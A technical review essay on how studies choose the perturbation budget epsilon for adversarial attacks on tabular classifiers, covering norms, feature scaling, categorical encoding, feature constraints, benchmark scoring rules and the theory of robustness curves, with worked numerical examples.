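# Choosing the perturbation budget epsilon for adversarial attacks on tabular data, and whether accuracy depends on it

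## What a perturbation budget means for a table of mixed features

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a deliberate change to an input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), limits the size of that change. Researchers developed both ideas mainly on images, where people can't see a small enough change to the pixels. They have since applied both to tabular data, which is used in credit scoring, fraud detection, network monitoring and hospital triage. One row of this data mixes sums of money, ages, counts and categories, and the field has no agreed way to set epsilon for such a mix.

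The choice of epsilon matters because researchers judge a model by its accuracy under attack at some epsilon. In some experiments on tabular data, this accuracy hardly changes even when epsilon increases many times over, although we would expect it to fall. The model may be robust, the attack may already have fooled it wherever it could at the smallest budget, or the attack may be too weak to use the larger budget. To tell these cases apart, we first need to know what epsilon measures.

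### Adversarial examples, norms and accuracy

Write x for a record (a list of numbers), y for its correct label and f for the classifier. In the usual definition, which *Boundary on the Table* (2025) states for tables, an adversarial example is an altered record x′ = x + δ with f(x′) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. Three norms matter most here:

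- L-infinity is the largest change to any one feature, max |δⱼ|. Under an L-infinity budget every feature may move by the full epsilon at once.
- L2 is the straight-line distance, √(Σ δⱼ²). All features draw on one shared allowance.
- L0 is the number of features that change, by whatever amount.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered records that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a given attack at a given epsilon. An attack can miss a perturbation within the budget that would cause an error, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the share of records that are safe at that epsilon.

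The attack success rate is the share of attacked records that end up misclassified, but the records counted vary between papers. If a model classifies 800 of 1,000 records correctly and an attack causes it to misclassify 400 of those, its robust accuracy is 40%. The attack success rate is 50% over the 800 records, or 60% over all 1,000, because the second count includes the 200 records the model already misclassified before the attack.

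Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, calculate an attack's success rate using only records that the model classified correctly before the attack. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, divide by all attacked records, including those the model already misclassified. On their Adult data set, which contains census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the Carlini-Wagner attack had a 14.76% success rate against a linear support vector classifier. That model already misclassified 14.65% of the unaltered records, so the attack had almost no effect.

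High success rates also need careful interpretation. FGSM, a one-step attack, had a success rate of 84.95% against logistic regression on Adult, and that model's clean accuracy was 85.26%. When an attack flips every prediction of a two-class model, the wrong predictions become correct, so the success rate equals the clean accuracy. That is probably what happened here, in which case 85% was the highest possible score.

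### Bounded and minimum-norm attacks

A bounded attack takes epsilon as given and looks for an error inside it. Formally, it maximises the model's loss J, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The simplest case is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, write as

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how fast the loss changes as each feature increases. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, moving each feature by exactly epsilon in the direction that increases the loss, except that a feature with zero gradient does not move.

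Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It starts at a random point within epsilon of x and repeats

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵢ, y))),

where α is the step size and Proj pulls the point back whenever it has left the permitted region. For L-infinity, that means clipping each feature to within epsilon of its original value. For L2, it means shrinking the whole change until its length is epsilon. The basic iterative method (BIM) is nearly the same attack, with the original record as its starting point.

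Step size and step count can limit PGD more tightly than epsilon does. To train their models, Rivas and Frank ran PGD from the clean record with a nominal budget of 0.3 and ten steps of 0.01. Ten such steps cover at most 0.10, as they point out, so raising epsilon from 0.3 to 3 would not have changed any attacked record. For their final tests, they set the step size to α = 2ε/10, so the attack's reach grew with epsilon.

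A minimum-norm attack minimises ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y, with no epsilon in the search. DeepFool treats the model as locally linear. For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, the distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, and DeepFool repeats this calculation until the prediction changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a weighted penalty that falls as the model gets closer to misclassifying the input.

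A minimum-norm attack finds a distance for each record, which is an upper estimate of the record's margin (the distance to the nearest point that the model classifies differently). One run is enough to draw a whole robustness curve, because the records broken at any epsilon are those with a distance of epsilon or less. *TabAttackBench* calls these attacks "unbounded", although a later passage mistakenly swaps the labels "bounded" and "unbounded".

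### Epsilon has no natural unit in a table

Pixel values in an image usually range from 0 to 255, so a given epsilon means the same thing for every pixel and roughly the same thing across images. The columns of a table have no common scale, so age and income, for example, must be rescaled before an attack can add up changes to them. The rescaling method determines how large a change a given epsilon allows in each column.

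*TabAttackBench* uses min-max scaling, which maps the lowest value in a column to 0 and the highest to 1. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) instead standardises each column by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, explicitly so that budgets apply in a normalised space. Both methods give the columns a common unit, but that unit depends on the spread of values in one particular data set.

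A hypothetical dataset has ages from 17 to 90 and weekly hours from 1 to 99. One record describes a 40-year-old who works 40 hours a week in a clerical job. With min-max scaling, an L-infinity epsilon of 0.3 lets an attack change the age by up to 0.3 × 73, or about 22 years, to anything from 18 to 62. The attack can also change the hours by up to 29 at the same time. If the features are standardised instead, and ages have a standard deviation of 13 years, the same epsilon lets the age change by only about 4 years.

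Min-max scaling also makes the unit depend on each column's minimum and maximum. One mistyped age of 120 would widen the range to 103 years and, at the same epsilon, raise the permitted change from 22 years to 31. The problem is worst in skewed columns. If capital gains run from 0 to 99,999 dollars and nearly everyone has none, an epsilon of 0.3 permits a change of about 30,000 dollars.

Categorical features pose a different problem. They are usually one-hot encoded, which gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. Moving our clerk to a sales job changes one 1 to a 0 and one 0 to a 1. The table below compares that change with some numeric ones, all on min-max scales.

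| Change to the record | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age up by 10 years | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Age up by 10 years, hours up by 10 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Age up by 22 years | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Job category changed | 2 columns (1 original feature) | 1.41 | 1 |

The category change has size 1 in L-infinity and √2, about 1.41, in L2, however similar the two jobs are. An L2 budget of 0.5 therefore rules it out unless the one-hot columns are multiplied by 0.35 or less, and the data don't determine that factor. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, describe how a budget small enough to keep numeric changes modest allows almost no category changes, while one large enough to allow them also allows extreme numeric changes.

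An attack that doesn't account for categorical features will still perturb their one-hot columns. At an L-infinity epsilon of 0.3, it can turn a job encoded as (0, 1, 0) into (0.3, 0.7, 0.3), which doesn't correspond to any job. Rounding to the largest entry recovers the original category for any epsilon below 0.5. Just above 0.5, every categorical feature in the record can change at once.

Without a budget, values can end up much further outside their valid range. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports a test on network traffic with HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels and shrinks a large change step by step. The one-hot columns for a connection's state should sum to 1, but values in the attacked records reached 247,739.

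Numbering the categories in a single column avoids the large jump but invents an order. With seven job types numbered 0 to 6 and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, neighbours are 0.17 apart and the first and last are 1 apart. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 would let an attack change the clerk's job only to one next to it on the list. A 2024 study by He and colleagues rejected this encoding for that reason. A third option is to lock the categories. On Adult, Rivas and Frank let the attack change six numeric columns and keep the 96 one-hot columns fixed.

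### Why budgets do not carry over

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give a rule of thumb for the norm: L-infinity for continuous features, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) for binary ones, and L2 for a mixture. Studies that follow it end up with epsilons in different norms, and these do not compare directly. For a change to d features,

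‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The largest L2 change that an L-infinity budget allows grows with the number of columns. Higgs, a physics data set in *TabAttackBench*, has 28 numeric features, so an L-infinity budget of 0.3 allows an L2 change of up to 0.3 × √28, or about 1.59. That is more than three times an L2 budget of 0.5. But the L2 budget lets a single feature move by 0.5, while the L-infinity budget stops it at 0.3, so each budget allows some changes that the other forbids.

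Even under the same norm, budgets are hard to compare across data sets. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) applies an L2 budget of 0.5 to several data sets. Its loan data have 47 columns after one-hot encoding, and its botnet data, built from network flows, have 756. Spread evenly, the budget allows a change of 0.073 per column in the loan data and 0.018 in the botnet data. It would allow 0.003 per column in a malware data set from a companion benchmark, which has 24,222 columns.

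An attack doesn't have to spread its changes evenly, and often it isn't allowed to change every column. Only 432 of the 756 botnet columns can change, which raises each column's even share to 0.024. On Adult, an L-infinity budget of 0.3 would allow an L2 change of about 3.0 over all 102 columns, but only 0.73 over the six columns that Rivas and Frank leave free. A reader needs the norm, the scaling, the encoding and the list of columns that can change to know what a stated epsilon permits.

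### Feature constraints

Staying within epsilon does not make a record possible. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, notes that even a minimal change can break the rules that a domain expert expects a record to obey. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* therefore adds a second condition to the set of allowed changes:

Δ(x) = {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies Ω},

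where Ω is the list of feature constraints. A valid adversarial example has to meet Ω as well as fool the model. The constraints come in four types, which the 2021 framework of Simonetto and colleagues set out:

- Fixed features are those that an attacker cannot alter. In the loan data, 19 features are under the lender's control.
- Value ranges set a floor and a ceiling for a feature, often the extremes seen in the training data.
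- Data types require whole numbers for counts and exactly one category from a set.
- Relations tie features to one another. The hostname in a web address cannot be longer than the whole address.

Fixed features and ranges are easy to enforce, since an attack can mask some columns and clip the others after every step. Relations are harder. In the loan data the instalment I follows from the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the term T:

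I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

A loan of 10,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14 dollars. If an attack lowers the loan to 9,000 dollars but leaves the instalment alone, the record is inconsistent, even if the change is small on a min-max scale. Changing the instalment to the correct 298.93 dollars as well uses more of an L2 budget. Rivas and Frank do not enforce such relations in their experiments on the Adult dataset. Their attack can change a person's years of education without changing the education category, so they claim robustness only in feature space.

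Ordinary attacks fail this test. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues ran plain PGD against neural networks for the loan and botnet data. It fooled the loan model on 22.2% of records and the botnet model on 100%, but none of the altered records were valid. They then passed PGD's output to a mathematical solver, which searched nearby for a valid record within epsilon. For the botnet data, the solver always found one, but none of these records fooled the model.

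### How benchmarks score an invalid record

When an attack produces an invalid record, *Constrained Adaptive Attack* counts that record as correctly classified. *Tabular Bench*, the companion benchmark by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), gets the same result by restoring the original record. Both studies attack only records that the model classified correctly before the attack, and only those in the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses or botnet traffic. Their robust accuracy therefore covers only that class, which makes up 0.7% of all records in the botnet data.

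The rule is reasonable because a system that checks its inputs would quarantine a loan application whose instalment does not match its terms, so the attacker would gain nothing by sending it. But under this rule, robust accuracy can no longer distinguish a robust model from an attack that fails to produce valid records. The plain PGD attack that fooled the botnet model every time would leave robust accuracy equal to clean accuracy. If a larger epsilon only made the attack produce more invalid records, the robustness curve would be flat, but this would not be evidence that the model was robust.

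## How published studies choose epsilon

Researchers who attack tabular models usually measure the change to a record with a norm. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies and found that 34 used a norm as an attack objective. They suggest this is probably because many of the attacks come from image research, where norms are standard, and because there is no agreed alternative. Twelve studies reported norms when evaluating their altered records, but didn't discuss what these implied about the records' plausibility. These counts don't show how common each way of setting epsilon is.

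For images, a small epsilon is meant to keep the change invisible. Tabular data has no equivalent test, and some researchers doubt that it needs one, since an applicant who gets a loan with an altered record has succeeded whether or not the change was small. Studies of tabular data have therefore chosen epsilon in other ways. Some use a conventional value, some choose it from the attack's success curve, some search for the smallest change that works, and some measure the spacing of the data.

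### Fixed values

The simplest rule is to use the same epsilon for every data set. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* and *Tabular Bench* do this with an L2 budget of 0.5. He and colleagues used an L-infinity budget of 0.3 in their 2024 study of imperceptibility. A 2026 study of intrusion detection used 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

Two of these budgets are also common in image research. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 is the usual choice for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and an L2 budget of 0.5 is common for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Tabular researchers may have adopted the numbers along with the attacks.

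These budgets make more sense for images, where they were first used. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a shift of 0.3 turns them grey but leaves the digit legible. The same shift in min-max scaled age turns our 40-year-old clerk into a 62-year-old. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so an L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each by 0.009, or about two of the 255 brightness steps. The same budget spread evenly over the 47 columns of the loan data changes each column by eight times as much.

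Fixed values have practical advantages. Research groups that use the same budget on the same data can compare their results directly. A value fixed in advance also stops researchers from choosing, after seeing the results, the epsilon that makes their attack or defence look best.

Some studies set a separate budget for each feature. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe two, by Ballet and colleagues and by Cartella and colleagues, that allow larger changes to features that domain experts consider less important, because an inspector is less likely to look at those features closely. This ties the budget to the application, but experts have to supply the importance weights and may disagree about them.

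### The plateau rule

*TabAttackBench* replaces the conventional number with a procedure. He and colleagues attacked four kinds of model on 11 data sets, which gives 44 combinations. The models were logistic regression, a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and two networks based on the transformer design, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run each attack at a series of budgets. The journal version of the paper, dated 2026, lists 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.
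2. For each combination of model, data set and attack, find the epsilon at which the success rate first levels off, so that a larger budget brings little or no improvement.
3. For each attack, take the value that step 2 selected most often, and use it for all later comparisons.

The third step is meant to make results comparable. The selected budgets varied so much that the researchers thought it would be misleading to compare models and data sets at their individual values. The common value was 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD, and 1 for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The last two don't use epsilon in their search, so the budget presumably acts as a cut-off, and the attack counts as failed on any record that needs a larger change.

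An appendix lists the value selected for every combination. Counting them shows how much variation the common value conceals:

| Attack | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5 | 9 | 23 | 3 | 4 |
| BIM | 5 | 10 | 22 | 6 | 1 |
| PGD | 5 | 7 | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| DeepFool | 0 | 4 | 7 | 16 | 17 |

For FGSM, the rule selects a budget of 0.07 for all four models on the Higgs physics data and 1 for the MLP on Adult. The common value of 0.3 is more than four times the Higgs budget and less than a third of the Adult one. At 0.3, FGSM's success rate against the MLP on Adult is only 30%. This model already misclassifies 17% of the unaltered records, so the attack adds only about 13 percentage points.

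The most frequent value also depends on which data sets the benchmark includes. DeepFool's common budget of 1 was selected for 17 combinations and 0.5 for 16, so one different result could have made 0.5 the common budget. For FGSM, 12 of the 23 selections of 0.3 come from a breast cancer data set and two wine data sets, and the two wine sets have the same source. Without those three data sets, 0.3 would lead 0.1 by only 11 to 9.

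The grid also adds some error. It has no value between 0.1 and 0.3, so a curve that levels off at 0.12 is recorded as leveling off at 0.3. Five of the budgets selected for FGSM are 0.07, but that value is not in the journal version's list of budgets, or in the 2025 preprint, where He and colleagues list the same budgets plus zero. The experiments must have covered at least one value that is missing from both lists.

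The paper also defines the selected budget in two ways. The main text defines it as the start of the plateau in success rate, while the appendix describes the same numbers as the budgets with the highest success rate. If the success rate keeps rising slowly as the budget grows, the two definitions can select very different budgets. The paper doesn't specify how small an improvement must be to count as a plateau.

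#### What the plateau rule assumes

The rule takes a level curve to mean that a larger budget would no longer help the attack, but the curve is also level when the attack doesn't work at all. On jm1, a data set for predicting software defects, the rule selected an epsilon of 0.01 for both the Carlini-Wagner attack against logistic regression and random noise. At a budget of 1, both had a success rate of 19.25%, exactly the share of unaltered records that the model gets wrong. Neither seems to have caused any new errors, so the curve was flat from the start and the rule selected the smallest budget available. Without the success rate, an epsilon of 0.01 would suggest that the slightest change makes the model fail.

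The rule also bases the attacker's budget on how much perturbation the attack needs. On a min-max scale, an L-infinity budget of 1 lets every numeric feature move from its lowest observed value to its highest. FGSM may need a budget that large against the MLP on Adult, but that is no reason to think a real attacker could make such large changes. Attacking a more robust model would require an even larger budget, which the rule's second step would allow.

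The common value in the third step is meant to prevent this, but the paper doesn't seem to apply it consistently. On house_16H, a housing data set, He and colleagues report that the L-infinity attacks moved records an L2 distance of 0.91 to 0.95 for logistic regression and TabTransformer, but only 0.29 to 0.36 for the MLP and FT-Transformer. They present this as a difference between models, but the individually selected budgets were 0.3 for the first two models and 0.1 for the other two. In the paper's full results, the distances for FGSM at 0.3 are 0.95, 0.94, 1.01 and 0.96 across the four models, so the threefold gap almost certainly came from the budgets.

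### Searching for the smallest sufficient epsilon

*MISLEAD* (Khazanchi, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2024) looks for the smallest epsilon that fools the model on each record, to try to keep the alteration undetectable. The attack needs only the model's predictions.

The researchers first use SHAP values to work out in which direction to change each feature. These values divide a prediction among the features according to how much each contributed. The researchers sort feature values into low, medium and high, and record which of these push a prediction towards or away from each class. This gives a table of directions for every pair of classes. On Iris, a classic data set with four measurements of flowers from three species, high petal measurements push the prediction towards one species and low ones towards another.

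A binary search then finds the epsilon:

1. Start with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 0.5.
2. Try an epsilon halfway between the limits. Push the features in the directions from the table, none by more than epsilon, and query the model.
3. If the model is fooled, keep the altered record and lower the upper limit to this epsilon. If not, raise the lower limit to it.
4. Repeat until the gap between the limits is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

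Suppose a record needs a change of 0.2 and the tolerance is 0.01. The search tries 0.25, 0.125, 0.188, 0.219, 0.203 and 0.195, then returns 0.203. At this tolerance, six attempts are enough for any record.

The search is reliable only if an attack that succeeds at one epsilon also succeeds at every larger one. This holds for a perfect attack, because a larger budget includes all the changes that a smaller one allows, but a real attack can overshoot. If an attack fools the model only between 0.1 and 0.2, it fails at 0.25, so the search moves upwards and never tries the values that work. In *TabAttackBench*, BIM's success rate against FT-Transformer did fall at larger budgets on several data sets.

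The search gives an upper estimate of the record's margin, as a minimum-norm attack does, and a better attack would lower the estimate. Whether an epsilon is "sufficient" therefore depends on the attack. On Iris, Khazanchi and colleagues compared their method, MISLEAD, with PGD and the fast gradient method, a close relative of FGSM, against a support vector machine (SVM). At an epsilon of 0.3, the fast gradient method fooled the model on 48% of records, PGD on 68% and MISLEAD on 86%.

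The search still relies on a fixed epsilon, like those in the other studies, as the largest change allowed. The researchers first set this limit at 0.5, and they raise it to 1 when they want a value for every record.

#### From one record to a whole data set

A benchmark usually needs a single epsilon, but the search gives a different one for each record. The results on Bank Marketing, a dataset on whether a bank's customers took up an offer, show the difficulty. The table gives the share of records on which the attack succeeded against each model. The two SVMs differ in the shape their decision boundaries can take, and XGBoost combines many decision trees.

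| Epsilon | SVM, curved boundary | SVM, linear boundary | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 95% | 86% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 96% | 94% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 97% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 97% | 99% | 100% |

Suppose we set each model's budget at the smallest tested epsilon for which the attack fools it on at least 95% of records. The linear SVM and logistic regression get 0.2, the curved SVM gets 0.3 and XGBoost gets 0.4. All four then look almost equally vulnerable, because the rule requires a success rate of at least 95% for every model. The difference in robustness shows up in the epsilons, so a study that uses this rule should report them as its result.

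The plateau rule fits these same figures only loosely. For the curved SVM, the success rate levels off at 0.3 but is highest at 0.4. For XGBoost, the plateau starts at 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, depending on whether a gain of four points or one point counts as an improvement.

The success rate can also level off and then rise again as epsilon grows. On Iris, Khazanchi and colleagues tried to make XGBoost label other flowers as virginica, the species with the largest petals. The attack succeeded on 29% of records at an epsilon of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, then on 59% at 0.6. Under the plateau rule, epsilon would be 0.3, which misses about half of the successes at 0.6. The later rise probably occurs because some versicolor flowers are close to virginica and can be misclassified with a small change, while setosa flowers have much smaller petals and need a far larger one.

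The encoding also affects which changes each epsilon allows on Bank Marketing. Half of the dataset's 20 features are categorical, and the researchers assign each category a number instead of using one-hot columns. Their software numbers text categories alphabetically, so at an epsilon of 0.3 a retired customer could become a student but not a technician.

### Setting epsilon from the distance between classes

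Another approach is to examine the data before any attack. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to Compare Adversarial Robustness of Classifiers from a Global Perspective*, relate epsilon to the distance between records of different classes. They report L-infinity values of 0.26 for HAR, a data set of smartphone sensor readings of human activity, and 0.88 for MNIST.

This distance matters because no classifier can be robust on two records of different classes if epsilon is at least half the distance between them. An attack could then move either record to the point halfway between them, and any label the classifier gives that point will be wrong for at least one of the two.

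The distances above give d/2 = 0.44 for MNIST and 0.13 for HAR. The conventional budget of 0.3 is below d/2 for MNIST, but for HAR it exceeds d itself. An attack on HAR can therefore turn a record into one from another class, and a model that changes its prediction may be classifying the altered record correctly.

The rule works best when the classes are well separated. In Iris, only setosa is. No setosa flower has a petal longer than 1.9 cm, and no flower of the other two species has one shorter than 3.0 cm. After min-max scaling, setosa is therefore at least 0.19 from the other species in L-infinity distance. But one versicolor flower and one virginica flower have identical petal measurements, and their sepals differ by only 1 mm in length and 2 mm in width, which puts them 0.08 apart. If the budget is half the distance between the closest pair, it is 0.04 for the whole data set, even though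 setosa is far enough from the other species to allow a larger one.

In many tables, two records can be identical but have different labels. For example, two loan applicants may have the same record, yet one repays and the other defaults because of something that isn't in the table. The distance between the classes is then zero, so epsilon must also be zero under a rule based on the closest pair of records from different classes. In *TabAttackBench*, all four models misclassify between 17% and 20% of the unaltered Adult records, perhaps partly because people with similar entries have incomes on both sides of $50,000.

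The median distance from each record to its nearest neighbour of another class is little affected by a few contradictory pairs, but it can be unstable in a table with one-hot categories. Any category change has size 1 in L-infinity, so a record's nearest neighbour of another class is at a distance of 1 unless some record of that class matches it in every category. Records with common combinations of categories will often have a close match, while those with rare combinations won't. The median can therefore jump from a small number to 1 if records without a match make up more than half of the data.

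Measuring distances only between records with the same categories avoids the jump, but leaves out every record without a match. Contradictory pairs could instead be deleted first, but this requires deciding how close two records must be to contradict each other, which is much like choosing an epsilon.

Some attacks use the data to limit each feature directly. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe one by Sheatsley and colleagues that keeps numeric features within the range observed in the record's class and uses only categories seen in that class. This method doesn't use distances between records, so contradictory labels don't reduce the budget to zero. The limits are still sensitive to extreme values. For example, a single borrower who repaid a very large loan would raise the upper limit on loan size for every record in that class.

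## What theory predicts as epsilon grows

Choosing epsilon picks one point on the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget. The curve's shape depends on how far each record lies from the nearest misclassified input, so we can work out much of it before running an attack.

### The robustness curve

Write m(x) for the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify record x. If the model classifies x correctly, m(x) is the record's margin. If the model already gets x wrong, m(x) is 0, and if no change works, m(x) is infinite. Against a perfect attack, robust accuracy is

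ρ(ε) = share of records with m(x) > ε.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the curve this way. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019), which proposed the name "robustness curve", plots error instead, so its curve starts at the model's ordinary error rate and rises.

For a test set of n records, the curve is a staircase. It starts at the clean accuracy and drops by 1/n at each correctly classified record's margin. Between two budgets a and b, with a < b, the drop is

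ρ(a) − ρ(b) = share of records with a < m(x) ≤ b.

The true curve is therefore flat between a and b exactly when no record has a margin in that range. It is steep where many margins lie close together.

A real attack may miss the smallest change and so overestimate m(x), which puts the measured curve on or above the true one.

### Why accuracy cannot rise with epsilon

For two budgets ε₁ < ε₂, every change of size at most ε₁ also has size at most ε₂. A perfect attack at ε₂ therefore fools the model on every record that a perfect attack at ε₁ does, so ρ(ε₂) ≤ ρ(ε₁).

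This argument also holds under feature constraints, provided the constraints, the model and the records are the same at both budgets. If researchers retrain the model for each epsilon, each accuracy value belongs to a different model's curve, so accuracy can rise with epsilon even when the attack works correctly.

For a fixed model, a measured rise in accuracy under attack as epsilon grows means the attack or the scoring has failed. The attack may have overshot, or it may have produced more invalid records at the larger budget, which some benchmarks count as correctly classified. Researchers can remove the rise by counting each success at a small budget as a success at every larger one, though this doesn't make the attack better at finding new errors.

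Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend this as a basic test. If the success rate falls as the budget grows, the attack is probably flawed. Their checklist also includes verifying that a larger budget "strictly increases" the success rate. Taken literally, that is too strong, because the argument above shows that accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, but it can stay flat.

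### The margin of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, we can calculate every margin exactly. The model computes a score, w·x + b, and its sign decides the class. To change the class, δ has to move the score to zero, so |w·δ| must be at least |w·x + b|. Hölder's inequality limits how far a change of a given size can move the score:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖ · ‖w‖\*.

Here ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. The dual of L-infinity is L1, the dual of L1 is L-infinity, and L2 is its own dual. The change must therefore have size at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*. Risse and colleagues give a change of exactly this size that reaches the boundary, so

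m(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*

for any record that the model classifies correctly.

Suppose a lender's model uses two features on min-max scales, income and years in the current job. Its score is 3 × income + 4 × years − 4.2, and it approves an applicant whose score is zero or more. An applicant with 0.5 on both features scores −0.7, and the model correctly rejects the application. The smallest change that would get it approved depends on the norm:

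| Norm of the change | Dual norm of the weights | Margin | Change to income | Change to years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| L2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.14 | +0.084 | +0.112 |
| L1 | 4 | 0.175 | 0 | +0.175 |

The L-infinity solution moves every feature by the same amount, each in the direction that helps the attack. FGSM makes this same move, so it is an optimal L-infinity attack on a two-class linear model, apart from rounding errors. It remains optimal if some features are locked or limited to a range, because each feature contributes to the score separately. Whole-number features, one-hot categories and relations between features can make it suboptimal.

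For a linear model, changing the norm only rescales the accuracy curve along the epsilon axis. In the lender's case, every L2 margin is 7/5 of the L-infinity margin, so a plateau between 0.1 and 0.5 in L-infinity becomes one between 0.14 and 0.7 in L2. With a curved boundary, changing the norm can also change the curve's shape. In an example from Göpfert and colleagues, every point lies at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola. The L2 curve has a single drop, while the L1 and L-infinity curves fall in several steps with plateaus between them.

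### A ceiling that depends only on the data

Some of the fall in accuracy is unavoidable. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2021) calculates an upper bound on robust accuracy from the records alone. The method pairs records that have different labels and that an attack can move to the same point. It forms as many pairs as possible, using each record at most once. Under attack, any model misclassifies at least one record in each pair.

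Suppose six past borrowers are described only by their scaled income. Three repaid, with incomes of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.90, and three defaulted, with incomes of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.58. If an attack can shift each income by up to ε, it can make two records identical when they are at most 2ε apart.

| Epsilon | Pairs that can meet | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | 100% |
| 0.02 | 0.62 and 0.58 | 83% |
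| 0.03 to just below 0.16 | 0.62 and 0.58; 0.50 and 0.44 | 67% |
| 0.16 and above | 0.90 and 0.58; 0.62 and 0.44; 0.50 and 0.20 | 50% |

So even the upper bound on accuracy stays flat over a range of epsilon, here from 0.03 to 0.16. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) plots a related upper bound for data sets including two image collections, and finds that it falls as epsilon grows, faster for some data sets than for others.

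Vos and Verwer use their ceiling to choose epsilons for their experiments. Unlike the rule based on the closest pair of records, this method still works when the data contain contradictory records, because each contradictory pair adds only one error.

The rest of a curve's shape depends on the model and the feature constraints. A true curve can be flat over a range of epsilon because accuracy has already reached zero, because no correctly classified examples have margins in that range, or because the constraints prevent an attack from changing the features any further.

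### Accuracy has already reached zero

Once epsilon reaches the largest margin in the test set, a perfect attack makes the model misclassify every record, so accuracy is zero and a larger budget can't lower it further. If a study's smallest budget is already that large, its accuracy curve will be flat at zero and won't show how accuracy changes at smaller budgets.

If every feature in a table is numeric and min-max scaled, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets an attack move each feature to the middle of its range, which makes all records identical. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about images, which an attack can turn solid grey. At this budget, no model can have robust accuracy above the share of the largest class. At a budget of 1, an attack can turn any record into any other. If the model has two classes and predicts each of them somewhere within the scaled range, its true robust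 accuracy is zero.

If measured accuracy levelled off well above zero at that budget, it would therefore suggest a weak attack, unless other constraints limited how the features could change. An L2 budget of 1 is much tighter, so a plateau there doesn't support the same conclusion.

### A gap in the margins

Suppose a model classifies four records correctly, with margins of 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.60. A perfect attack gives these results:

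| Epsilon | Records on which the attack succeeds | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 1 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0% |

Accuracy is 25% at an epsilon of 0.1 and still 25% at 0.5, a budget five times as large. The model is fragile on three of the four records and robust on the other, and no attack could lower accuracy further at 0.5. A study that tested only 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 would miss both drops in accuracy.

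Gaps can be much larger than this in data with yes-or-no features. Göpfert and colleagues analyse an artificial data set in which one feature is either −1 or +1 and matches the label with probability p. A classifier that uses only this feature has its boundary at zero, so every record is 1 away from the boundary. The classifier's robust accuracy stays at p for every epsilon below 1, then falls to zero.

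Tables contain many discrete columns. If a model relies entirely on a column coded 0 or 1 and switches its prediction at 0.5, every margin is 0.5. If the attack must keep the column at 0 or 1, every margin is 1. Counts also change in steps. A count of late payments that ranges from 0 to 10 has steps of 0.1 after min-max scaling, so L-infinity budgets of 0.11 and 0.19 allow the same changes to it.

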